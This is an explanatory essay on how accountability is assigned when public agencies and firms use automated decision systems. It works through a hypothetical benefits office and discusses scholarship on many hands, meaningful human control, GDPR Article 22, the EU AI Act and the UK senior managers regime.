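# Decision boundaries: who answers when institutions use automated systems

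## What accountability means and why automation makes it hard to place

Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Public agencies, banks, hospitals and employers now hand parts of their decisions to automated systems, which range from simple rule-following programs to AI models. The duty does not pass to the software along with the work, so somebody still has to answer for the result. A decision boundary is an explicit statement of what an automated system may settle, what a person must settle, and who answers for each. (Machine-learning engineers use the same phrase for the surface that separates two classes of data, which is a different thing.)

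A hypothetical benefits office shows why automation makes accountability hard to place. Its system compares benefit claims with payroll records and sends out 6,000 notices a day, each telling a claimant that the office has paid too much and demanding the money back. Twenty caseworkers see the notices on a screen before they go out, and each notice carries the name of the caseworker who approved it. One morning a notice goes to a woman who owes nothing. Her employer had corrected a payroll entry, and the system counted the original and the correction as two separate wages.

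Several people might have to answer to her. The caseworker approved the notice, and his name is on it. His manager set how many notices the team must clear each day. The agency's head chose to buy the system and run it at this scale. The supplier wrote the rule that treats a corrected entry as a second wage. All of them contributed to the mistake, and each can blame the others with some justification.

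### Actor and forum

Much of the later writing on AI and accountability builds on a 2007 definition by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify what it did. The forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens keeps the definition narrow on purpose, because "accountability" had come to mean good government in general, and in that broad sense it is very hard to establish whether an agency is accountable.

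The narrow definition excludes transparency, participation and control, which are often called accountability. An agency that publishes its error rates is transparent, but it has not yet accounted to anyone, because no particular body has to read the figures and ask about them. Consulting claimants before a system launches is participation, but it happens before the conduct that needs explaining. Giving orders to staff is control, but the person who gives them does not have to hear any justification.

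Scholars have disagreed over whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a penalty separates being held to account from merely supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still get wrongs put right. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies the same scheme to AI but argues that accountability requires a sanction. He sometimes treats the AI itself as the actor that a forum questions and punishes. Elsewhere, the forum questions a responsible party about the AI, which fits Bovens's definition better because his actors are individuals and organisations. The software in the benefits office can produce a log, but nobody can dismiss, fine or embarrass it.

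The woman with the wrong notice could, in principle, turn to several forums. A tribunal would ask whether the notice was lawful. An audit office would ask how many of the 6,000 were wrong and what the errors cost. Members of parliament would question the minister. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Forums want different information and apply different standards, so an agency can satisfy one and fail another.

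Accountability is easy to confuse with moral responsibility, which concerns whether somebody deserves blame. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets out the standard account, on which people are morally responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse people who chose not to know or neglected to find out. Legal liability is a third concept, a duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, which the law can impose even where nobody was morally at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that discussions of computing often conflate responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on who must pay overlooks other useful parts of responsibility, such as answerability.

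In the benefits office, these can fall on different parties. The agency head may have to account to parliament for an error she neither caused nor could have foreseen. The office may have to repay the woman's bank charges even though no one there did anything wrong. A programmer at the supplier may have known that corrected entries broke the rule and kept quiet, and no forum may ever learn of him.

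### Many hands

Even before institutions used automated systems, it was hard to decide whether the caseworker, the manager, the agency head or the supplier was responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson thought the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together, distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each individual had caused and whether they could have done otherwise.

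In his later paper, Thompson rejects the common office excuse that "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have." The factual claim is often true, because organisations can replace people easily. But if the excuse clears one caseworker, it also clears every colleague who would have stepped in, which leaves nobody responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have required it in the absence of any other sufficient act. He also advises describing the outcome narrowly. For example, one person may well have caused the release of a matching rule that nobody had tried on corrected payroll entries, even though no single person caused the distress of everyone who received a wrong notice.

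Even so, the harm done by a large organisation often exceeds the faults of the individuals in it, and Thompson accepts that this can be true even after a fair inquiry has given everyone their share of blame. He proposes that the organisation, or an outside body, name particular people to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If the organisation fails again, there will be somebody who neglected a known duty. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which Thompson admits conflict, because inside knowledge tends to come from closeness to the people under scrutiny.

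A forum cannot always wait for such a reform. Bovens describes four ways in which it can deal with many hands when a case is already before it:

- It can treat the organisation as a single actor. Courts often do this, and it spares them the search for individuals.
- It can call the person at the top, who takes the blame in public and deals with subordinates inside.
- It can hold every member answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks appropriate only in special circumstances, such as a small cabinet.
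- It can judge each individual on their own contribution, as a medical disciplinary tribunal does.

Bovens considers individual judgement the most morally adequate option, but it requires the forum to find out who did what, which was the original problem.

Computers make that search harder. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit for machine learning. One is many hands. Developers can also dismiss errors as "bugs", arguing that software always has some. Staff can blame the computer as though it were a moral actor, as when a caseworker tells the woman that "the system" has found a debt. And the technology industry can own its software while denying responsibility for what it does. A better organisation chart would help with many hands but do little about the other barriers. A purchase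 contract that obliges the supplier to disclose and repair known errors might do more.

### Where the discretion goes

Automation also changes who makes the decision. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced this change in two Dutch agencies. They focused on discretion, which is officials' freedom to choose how a rule applies to the person in front of them.

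Officials at one student grant agency once had a great deal of leeway. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Computers came in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Each automated step forced the agency to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Under a new law of 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person looked at the application only if the student objected. From about 1996 applicants increasingly entered their own data, and the clerks' jobs began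 to disappear too.

The Netherlands also automated speeding fines. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and a judge could weigh the circumstances. The country then moved traffic offences into administrative law. Cameras photographed the number plate, and a central agency's computers used the data to issue a fine without anyone considering the case. A driver who could show that a road sign had been missing might previously have persuaded the prosecutor to reduce the fine, but the new law did not allow this.

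Bovens and Zouridis call the old arrangement a street-level bureaucracy and the new one a system-level bureaucracy. Discretion moved from caseworkers to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who turn a statute into software. They must decide what a vague term means and which records to link, and these decisions have legal content. In the student-grant system, for example, the administrative court did not accept the designers' interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, which they had built into the algorithm. A misreading in the software harms everyone to whom the rule applies, rather than just one caseworker's claimants, and they cannot tell from their letters who chose that interpretation.

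Automation also brought gains. Decisions no longer depended on whether an official had seen the applicant arrive by car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies which found that decisions were legally much sounder when expert systems fully supported them. Their own evidence is limited to two large agencies that applied detailed if-then rules to thousands of similar cases, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or ordinary policing would change in the same way. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens later applied the term, in the chapter *Automated Discretion* (2020), to organisations that use data science to direct their resources and interventions, so they did not regard it as a description of only one period of Dutch administration.

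If the decision moves away from the official handling the case, accountability for it splits into two kinds. Case-level accountability covers each decision, including who approved a notice and why. System-level accountability covers the choice to run a system and its overall results, so someone has to explain why the office counts a corrected payroll entry as a second wage and how often its notices are wrong. An official in the old grants department could answer for his decision about a student because he had made up his own mind. The caseworker in the benefits office can give his name as the approver, but he may not be able to explain the decision.

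### The decision boundary

An agency that wants somebody to answer for its decisions therefore needs a decision boundary, a written statement of where those decisions are made. The benefits office's boundary might allow the system to issue a notice when the payroll and claim records agree and the sum is below £200. A caseworker would have to decide every case with a sum of £200 or more, conflicting records or a corrected payroll entry. The head of debt recovery would answer for the automatic notices as a group, and each caseworker would answer for their own decisions.

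The phrase "decision boundary" is not yet standard in this sense, and the consultancy Insynergy claims it as a trademark. Its *Decision Boundary* page defines the phrase as an explicit limit at which judgement must stop, escalate or refuse, and its *Decision Design* page describes it as the line where responsibility begins and ends before any automation runs. Both pages describe the firm's own product, so they show that the phrase is in use but give no evidence that the method works. Similar terms appear in research papers. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, lists "boundary setting" among the ways to govern decisions to which people and AI both contribute. He also distinguishes authority, the permission to commit the organisation, from accountability, the obligation to explain oneself to a forum.

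The line is harder to see when the work involves AI agents, systems that carry out several steps towards a goal and act through software tools. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) distinguish two boundaries that older software tended to keep together. The interface boundary is where a user starts a task and where the software routes the work. The accountability boundary is where the evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility for the result lie. An agent can move the interface boundary without moving the accountability boundary. For example, a claimant might ask a general-purpose assistant on her phone why she owes money, and the assistant might use the supplier's matching service and another firm's translation tool, but the office still has to justify the notice.

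If the assistant's operator holds the only record of which data the system used and who reviewed it, the office must defend a decision without the evidence it needs. Hydari and Muzaffar describe a related problem called rule debt. When a manager instructs an agent to ignore debts below a certain sum, the office acquires a rule with no formal owner, version history or test record. Someone will eventually have to find that rule and reconcile it with official policy.

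In their theory, whether an organisation can hand off a task entirely depends on the cost of checking the output and on whether another party can take responsibility for the task. A firm might delegate extracting figures from documents but keep the sign-off of an audit. These propositions come with worked examples, but nobody has yet tested them on data from real organisations.

### Authority and capacity

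A boundary can name a person who is in no position to answer. A test for this comes from Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, who write about software teams in which AI agents produce code, automated checks examine it and a person approves it before release. Authority, in their terms, is the formal right to trigger a decision that binds. An entity can hold it without understanding anything. Capacity is the ability to reconstruct, in the time available, what went into the decision, how the system processed it and how it might have gone wrong. A person or body owns a decision only if it has both. Where none does, there is a responsibility vacuum. For a decision D and any entity E:

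Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

In words, the decision took effect, and nobody both had the right to make it and was able to understand it.

Romanchuk and Bondar attribute the vacuum to volume. Let G be the rate at which decisions arrive for approval and H the rate at which reviewers can properly check them. While G is no greater than H, reviewers can answer for what they approve. In the benefits office, G is 6,000 a day. If a proper check takes ten minutes, twenty caseworkers on eight-hour days can manage 960. To clear all 6,000, they would have to spend only 96 seconds on each. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once G exceeds some multiple of H, review becomes a ritual in which reviewers still sign but rely on whatever the automated checks report. Adding more checks does not help, because reviewers have no more time and read the results of the checks instead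 of the underlying material.

They argue, without measurements, that such a threshold must exist, and they do not say where it lies. Experiments would have to show whether review fails suddenly or gradually. They also limit the claim to decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong, which would cover a false demand for money. The ownership test does not depend on the threshold and can fail at any volume. Hill describes a single decision that passes from an analyst to an AI summary, then to a manager's briefing and an executive's signature. Everyone does competent work, but the assumptions and doubts the executive needed to see are lost in the process.

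Real institutions have come close to the extreme case. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* cites a claim-review system at the US health insurer Cigna, which reportedly let company physicians deny claims in batches at an average of 1.2 seconds each. The physicians had authority over the claims, but it is hard to believe they could assess each one in that time.

The wrong notice also fails the test, because none of the four parties involved owned the decision. The caseworker had authority over the notice but only 96 seconds to consider it. The manager could have held it back but knew no more about it than the caseworker did. The agency head could have stopped the whole system but had never seen the matching rule. The supplier's engineers understood the rule but had no right to issue or withdraw a notice. Even if one of them had owned the decision, accountability would also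 require that owner to face a forum that can ask questions and impose consequences.

There are four main views on how to fill the gap in accountability. The first is that a person must decide each case, with the time and power to depart from what the system proposes. The second is that the institution running the system, and a named senior person within it, should answer for the results as a whole. The third is that the developer should answer, because it made the design choices and may be the only party able to correct them. Finally, some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held accountable for certain harms, though their critics reply that a responsible person can nearly always be found.

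## The view that a person must decide each case

A caseworker with the power to cancel the wrong notice would have done so after a short conversation with the woman who received it and a look at the corrected payroll entry. Those who think a person must decide each case believe the office owed her that conversation before it demanded any money.

Supporters of this view first argue that rules can't anticipate every case. Whoever writes a rule has to choose in advance which facts will count, and eventually a case will involve a fact the writer never considered. A person deciding the case can notice that fact, ask about it and depart from the rule, as Dutch prosecutors could before their country automated its speeding fines.

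The view also applies to cases that the rule fits well. Someone who loses a benefit or a loan may want to know why, and to see that whoever made the decision understood her side. An automated decision can be correct without giving her that.

### Rules, standards and hearings

Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) bases the legal version of this argument on American public law. Due process requires an agency to tell people what it intends to do and to give them a chance to be heard. Citron argued that automated benefit systems undermined both notice and hearings. Some kept no record of the facts and rules behind a decision, so the agency could not explain it. Officers who heard appeals tended to presume that the computer was right. They were supposed to examine each case afresh, but several workers might have entered their conclusions about a claimant without recording what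 she had told them, which left the officers without the original facts to review.

Citron would let software make some decisions. She distinguishes rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of fifty miles an hour, fixes the outcome for a set of facts in advance. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves an official to judge the facts afterwards. Software applies rules, so an agency that automates a standard turns it into a rule, perhaps unintentionally. Citron would automate where consistency matters more than discretion, and keep officials where the law lets people plead extenuating circumstances or provides that a decision maker "may" act.

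In Florida, for example, eligibility workers telephoned claimants to judge whether hardship justified paying them beyond the usual time limit, and entered their finding into the automated system. The benefits office could divide its work in the same way, because comparing a wage with a threshold calls for a rule, while deciding whether to demand £900 at once from someone behind on her rent calls for a standard.

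Citron was writing about programs built from explicit rules. A current language model can read a claimant's letter and produce a reasoned assessment of her hardship, so it is harder to argue that software can only apply rules. The claim that she is entitled to a person she can question is unaffected, because it never depended on what the software could do.

One objection is that discretion lets prejudice back in, as it did when the Dutch official deciding an individual case judged a student by his car. Citron answers that officials should have to show their reasoning. The software can list the factors they should consider and require them to enter their reasons and the weight they gave each factor. She also wants hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's findings, and systems to keep an audit trail that records every rule applied and who entered which facts.

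Her own evidence poses a harder problem for the view. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One of them denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. The system made hundreds of thousands of errors. Eligibility workers reviewed its recommendations and formally made the final decisions, but this did not protect the claimants. Workers had to enter fictitious data to get round the faults, which suggests that they could see some of the mistakes but had no proper way to correct them.

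### Tracking and tracing

If a person's approval is not enough, supporters of this view must explain what else the person has to contribute. The most developed explanation comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments have called for "meaningful human control". Some participants hold that letting a machine decide who dies is wrong in itself, however well it performs. Others say that an operator must make a new decision shortly before each attack, which is the strictest form of the case-by-case view.

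Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, reject that requirement. They argue that a human presence is not enough, because the operator may only press a button when a light comes on. In their view it is also unnecessary, because people can control an outcome from a distance if they have designed and deployed the system properly. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, and intend them for civilian systems as well.

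Tracking requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. It must also respond correctly if the facts change. In the benefits office, the reason for sending a notice is that the office has paid too much, which gives two tests:

- If the office had paid the claimant too much, the system would flag her claim.
- If it had not, the system would leave her claim alone.

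The matching system failed the second test because it responded to the number of payroll entries rather than the number of wages. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background. It gave good results on other photos but misclassified a husky photographed in the snow.

They accept that a system need not be perfect and that people must set a threshold for how reliable it has to be for its purpose. But accuracy about wages would not satisfy the condition by itself. If the law requires the office to spare claimants in hardship, the system must also respond to hardship or leave those cases to someone who can.

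Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Responsibility can come from an earlier choice, as it does for a drunk driver who could not control the car at the moment of the crash but had chosen to drink. An agency head who launched the matching system without asking how it handled corrections would be in a similar position.

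In the benefits office, the supplier's engineers understand the matching rule but assume that caseworkers will catch its mistakes. The caseworkers know that their names are on the notices but assume that the rule is sound. Each group has half of what tracing requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern among programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it. They conclude that there is a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

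Tracing is weaker in one respect than Romanchuk and Bondar's ownership test, which requires the same person or body to have both authority and capacity. An engineer who understood the rule and accepted responsibility for it would satisfy tracing even if she had no right to withdraw a notice, and the claimant would still have nobody to ring. Anyone who thinks the claimant is owed a hearing will therefore want more than tracing's two conditions.

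Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do help with deciding which cases need a person. They suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under control if it had its own lane. The equivalent boundary in the benefits office sends every corrected payroll entry to a caseworker, so that the system never processes the cases it handles badly.

### When a score is already the decision

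Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, makes part of the case-by-case view a legal right. It protects people from decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

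The exceptions make Article 22 much weaker than the view behind it. When an exception applies, the machine can decide first, and a person needs to become involved only if somebody complains. The Dutch student grants agency worked much the same way after 1986.

Whether the right applies then depends on what counts as the decision. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes the case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first determined the scope of the right. A woman known as OQ had failed to get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers,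 not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) rejected that division of labour. The Court identified three conditions for Article 22 to apply, and found that the score met all of them:

- There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
- It must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
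- It must affect the person significantly. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

Where a lender draws "strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself the decision. The Court's second argument was that any other reading would leave a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The bank might have to explain it but generally could not, because it did not have the information, so nobody could have honoured OQ's right to an explanation.

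The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so this kind of scoring by credit agencies is unlawful unless it falls under an exception. A national law that authorises it must provide safeguards, including human intervention and a chance to challenge the result.

The ruling's reach is less certain. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on a finding of fact about how banks used the score. A lender that treated the score as one consideration among several might get a different ruling, and the Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, Hamburg's data protection commissioner saw wider implications on the day of the judgment and compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for others to make.

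If a court found that the twenty caseworkers approved nearly every notice, it could treat the match as the decision under the first argument in *OQ*, and the caseworkers' signatures would not take it outside Article 22. The second argument fits less well, because the benefits office runs the system itself and can demand information from its supplier. A court could reasonably distinguish this case from *OQ*, but the office would be unwise to rely on the court doing so.

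Article 22 may also change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. In Vorniceanu (2026), *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights objects that the proposal loosens the test of contractual necessity. She argues that if necessity depends on how a firm has designed its service, a firm could justify automation by building a business that relies on it. This is a critic's reading, but the concern is real, because a lender could then qualify for the exception through its own design choices.

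The proposal is not yet law. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that EU governments agreed their position on the GDPR changes on 21 October 2026. Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### What the person has to do

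Article 22 does not specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. European regulators' 2018 guidance partly fills this gap by ruling out token gestures and calling for someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. More recent laws include such a test in their text.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the British version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling was used to reach it. The Act also relaxes the restriction by generally letting organisations automate significant decisions if they tell people, let them make representations and provide human review on request. Tighter limits apply where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's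 Office, had already said in its AI guidance that reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation alongside other relevant factors and be able to go against it.

California's privacy regulations are more specific. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. They must also review the output together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A business whose staff do all this falls outside the rules. A California law of September 2026 on AI-only dismissals raises the similar question of how much a manager must contribute before a dismissal no longer counts as the system's decision.

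The caseworkers in the benefits office would probably fail the Californian test if it applied to them. They have authority over the notices, but in 96 seconds they can hardly review both the payroll history and the match result, and no one has taught them how the system treats corrections.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies whether or not a person makes the final decision. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

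In general, Article 14 does not require anyone to examine each case. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. The Act classes as high-risk the AI systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. But the Act's definition of AI may exclude programs that only execute rules written by people. In that case, Article 14 would not apply to the office's matching system, but Article 22 still would.

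The EU has also delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties. It adopted the AI part of its omnibus package on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* explains.

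| Rule | What brings it into play | What it asks of the person | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision that rests solely on automated processing | No definition in the article; regulators ask for authority and competence to change the decision | In force; amendments under negotiation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Involvement must be meaningful, taking account of the extent of profiling | Enacted June 2025, with commencement in stages |
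| California privacy regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Know how to use the output, review it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | Duties on automated decisions apply from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk AI system, whoever makes the final decision | Be able to understand, interpret, override and stop the system | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

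### The token human

Three of these rules give organisations a reason to add a person whose presence changes nothing. If the benefits office sent its notices automatically, Article 22 would require a legal basis and safeguards, and the woman could ask for an explanation of the logic involved. The office can instead put a caseworker in front of a screen and claim that the article does not apply. She may then have fewer rights, and no more human attention, than if the office had openly automated the decision.

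One reply is to look at how much the output determines the result, as the CJEU did. This makes it harder to pass off a signature as a decision, but the rate at which people follow a system is ambiguous. Suppose 3 per cent of the 6,000 daily notices are wrong. Caseworkers who caught every error would stop 180 and approve 97 per cent, while caseworkers who read nothing would approve them all. The two rates are close, although only the first group is deciding anything. To tell the groups apart, a court or regulator would need to know which notices they stopped and what they examined before approving the rest.

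California defines the work that the person must do, which is more promising because an investigator can ask what information the reviewer saw and whether they knew how to interpret it. Citron's requirement of written reasons would add evidence about individual cases. But an office can write instructions that satisfy every part of the definition and then set a daily quota that makes them impossible to follow. Such a test has to cover the time available to the reviewer as well as their formal powers.

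The British approach gives organisations less reason to pretend that a person made an automated decision, because they can lawfully admit the automation if they provide notice and review on request. The drawback is that the law no longer requires a person to make the initial decision. Claimants who do not understand the notice, or are afraid to challenge the decision, may never reach the human who could help them. Someone who believes that every claimant is owed individual judgement would consider this a large concession.

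### Who chose the standard

Even a diligent reviewer with plenty of time may fail to ask the most important question. In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) imagines a recruiter whose firm uses AI to rank job applicants. The firm trained the system on its past hiring records to predict who will be a "high performer". The recruiter can override any ranking, and the firm can say exactly who approved each choice. But she has inherited the standard behind the rankings and has never considered whether the firm's old records are a good guide to merit.

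Walton, an independent researcher who runs a company that builds AI systems for small businesses, argues that meaningful human control can identify someone to hold responsible without ensuring that anyone has exercised the relevant judgement. He locates that judgement at five points: the purpose of the system, the standard its outputs must meet, the checking of those outputs, the decision to act on them, and the final form for which someone answers. He argues from examples in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but the distinction is useful. In the benefits office, a caseworker can check a notice and decide to send it, but she has no say over what counts as a second wage.

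The criticism is a little unfair to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, because their tracking condition already requires a system to respond to the right reasons. A hiring system that merely reproduced the firm's old preferences could fail that condition. But their account allows the relevant reasons to come from designers or policymakers, so the recruiter might never have to consider them.

It is not obvious that a caseworker should decide for herself what counts as a wage. Caseworkers already apply statutes they did not write, and nobody thinks this makes their decisions empty. If each of the twenty caseworkers could define a wage, two claimants with identical payroll records might receive different answers, which would recreate the arbitrariness of the old Dutch grants department. Walton does not require this either, since he allows someone to settle a standard in advance or reopen it in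 a particular case.

The more defensible version of the view therefore lets caseworkers depart from the standard when a claimant's circumstances do not fit it, and refer the standard itself to someone with the authority to change it. A caseworker who notices that corrected entries keep producing false debts should be able to cancel the notice in front of her. She also needs to know whom to tell about the others, because cancelling one notice leaves the matching rule in place for the next claimant.

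## The view that the institution and a named senior person must answer

Supporters of institutional accountability argue that an agency head and her office should answer for an automated system's results as a whole, even if she never saw a particular wrong notice. She chose what the system is for, how many people check its output and what happens when it fails. She can also change the matching rule, hire more staff or lower the number of notices the team must clear, while the caseworker who cancels a wrong notice has no power to do any of these.

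The office can also see patterns that its caseworkers can't. At an error rate of 3 per cent, each caseworker handles about nine wrong notices a day, and they may look like unrelated slips. The office has the records of all 180. It might find that most involve a corrected payroll entry, and it could prevent those by changing one rule. The office also saves on staff, because a ten-minute check of every notice would take 125 caseworkers and it employs twenty. Since it keeps the savings, it seems fair that it should answer for the errors.

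If only the organisation is accountable, it may treat compensation as a running cost while each manager assumes that someone else is watching the system. A named senior person has a known duty to monitor the organisation, of the kind Thompson proposed. She answers for running the system at this scale with these safeguards and for what she did once errors appeared, but not as though she had approved every notice herself.

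A low overall error rate does not help a woman who is wrongly told that she owes money, so institutional accountability must also let her appeal to a person. The case-by-case view goes further and requires someone to look at her file before she complains.

### Evidence before use

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) makes the best-known argument for moving accountability from reviewers to institutions. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people generally cannot do the checking these policies require. The policies also allow an agency to adopt a flawed system, point to the reviewer as a safeguard and let the reviewer take the blame.

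Green would let government agencies use algorithms, but only if the agency justified using one for the decision in question and showed evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The justification would then need democratic review and approval before the agency could start. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency. At present, an agency can often satisfy the rules by putting a person in the process, and critics have to show that the person makes no difference.

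The benefits office could gather the evidence in a trial. It could mix 200 notices it knows are wrong with the real ones and count how many the caseworkers stop when they have 96 seconds to review each notice. If they stopped only 40, the office could not present their review as a safeguard. It would have to send fewer notices, redesign the check or abandon the plan.

Caseworkers who know about such a trial may take more care than usual, and a check that works at first may fail years later. The approving body would also depend on the agency's own evidence, and its members might have little time to study it. Green's proposal therefore needs repeated tests after launch, preferably by someone outside the agency.

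Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, gives even less weight to review at the end of the process. He describes an "oversight fallacy", in which officials attach accountability to visible outcomes although the important choices are made when the system is designed and authorised. He imagines a city that lets one platform coordinate traffic, energy prices, policing and budgets. The platform gradually moves investment towards neighbourhoods that already perform well. No single decision is clearly wrong, and no official can fully explain how the system balanced its goals.

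Santoro distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, where nobody has authorised a trade-off between values. In the benefits office, counting a corrected entry as a second wage is an administrative error. How many false demands the public should tolerate in order to recover real overpayments is a political question, and a minister should be able to defend the answer.

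He wants governments to set limits in advance on what a system may optimise, which data it may use, and when it may act alone or must pause for review. Suppliers would have to demonstrate those limits before winning a contract. His integrated city is hypothetical, and he accepts that public administration has not fully adopted systems of this kind. He divides responsibility for the limits among legislatures, regulators, city leaders and agencies, which could recreate the problem of many hands unless each limit has a named owner.

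### The British senior managers regime

The UK's financial sector has the most developed rules for naming such an owner. A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped accountability for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed, for banks in 2016 and later for most other financial firms. Two regulators enforce it: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

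A regulator must approve each senior manager before they take up the post. The firm must also supply a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business that the manager answers for. If something goes wrong, the regulator can look up who was responsible at the time instead of working it out from emails and committee minutes.

The law then imposes what regulators call the duty of responsibility. To penalise a senior manager under it, a regulator has to show that:

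- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach occurred; and
- the manager did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of someone in that position to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but in 2016 it put the burden of proof on the regulators. A manager found not to have taken reasonable steps may face a fine, public censure or a ban from senior posts.

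What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances, including what the manager knew or should have known, and whether they kept checking work they had delegated. The PRA's case against Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, gives some idea of the standard. In 2018 the bank moved its customer records to a new computer platform, and many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620 for relying on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without examining them closely enough. The fine was imposed under a related conduct rule that also requires reasonable steps.

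The regime does not cover the benefits office, but suppose a bank used the same matching system to chase customers for money they did not owe. The regulator would first have to show that the bank had broken a rule. It would then find the manager whose statement covered debt collection and ask what she had done. Reading the supplier's brochure would not be enough, but she would have a good defence if she had asked about corrected payroll entries, tested the answer and set a limit on errors, even if a few wrong demands still went out.

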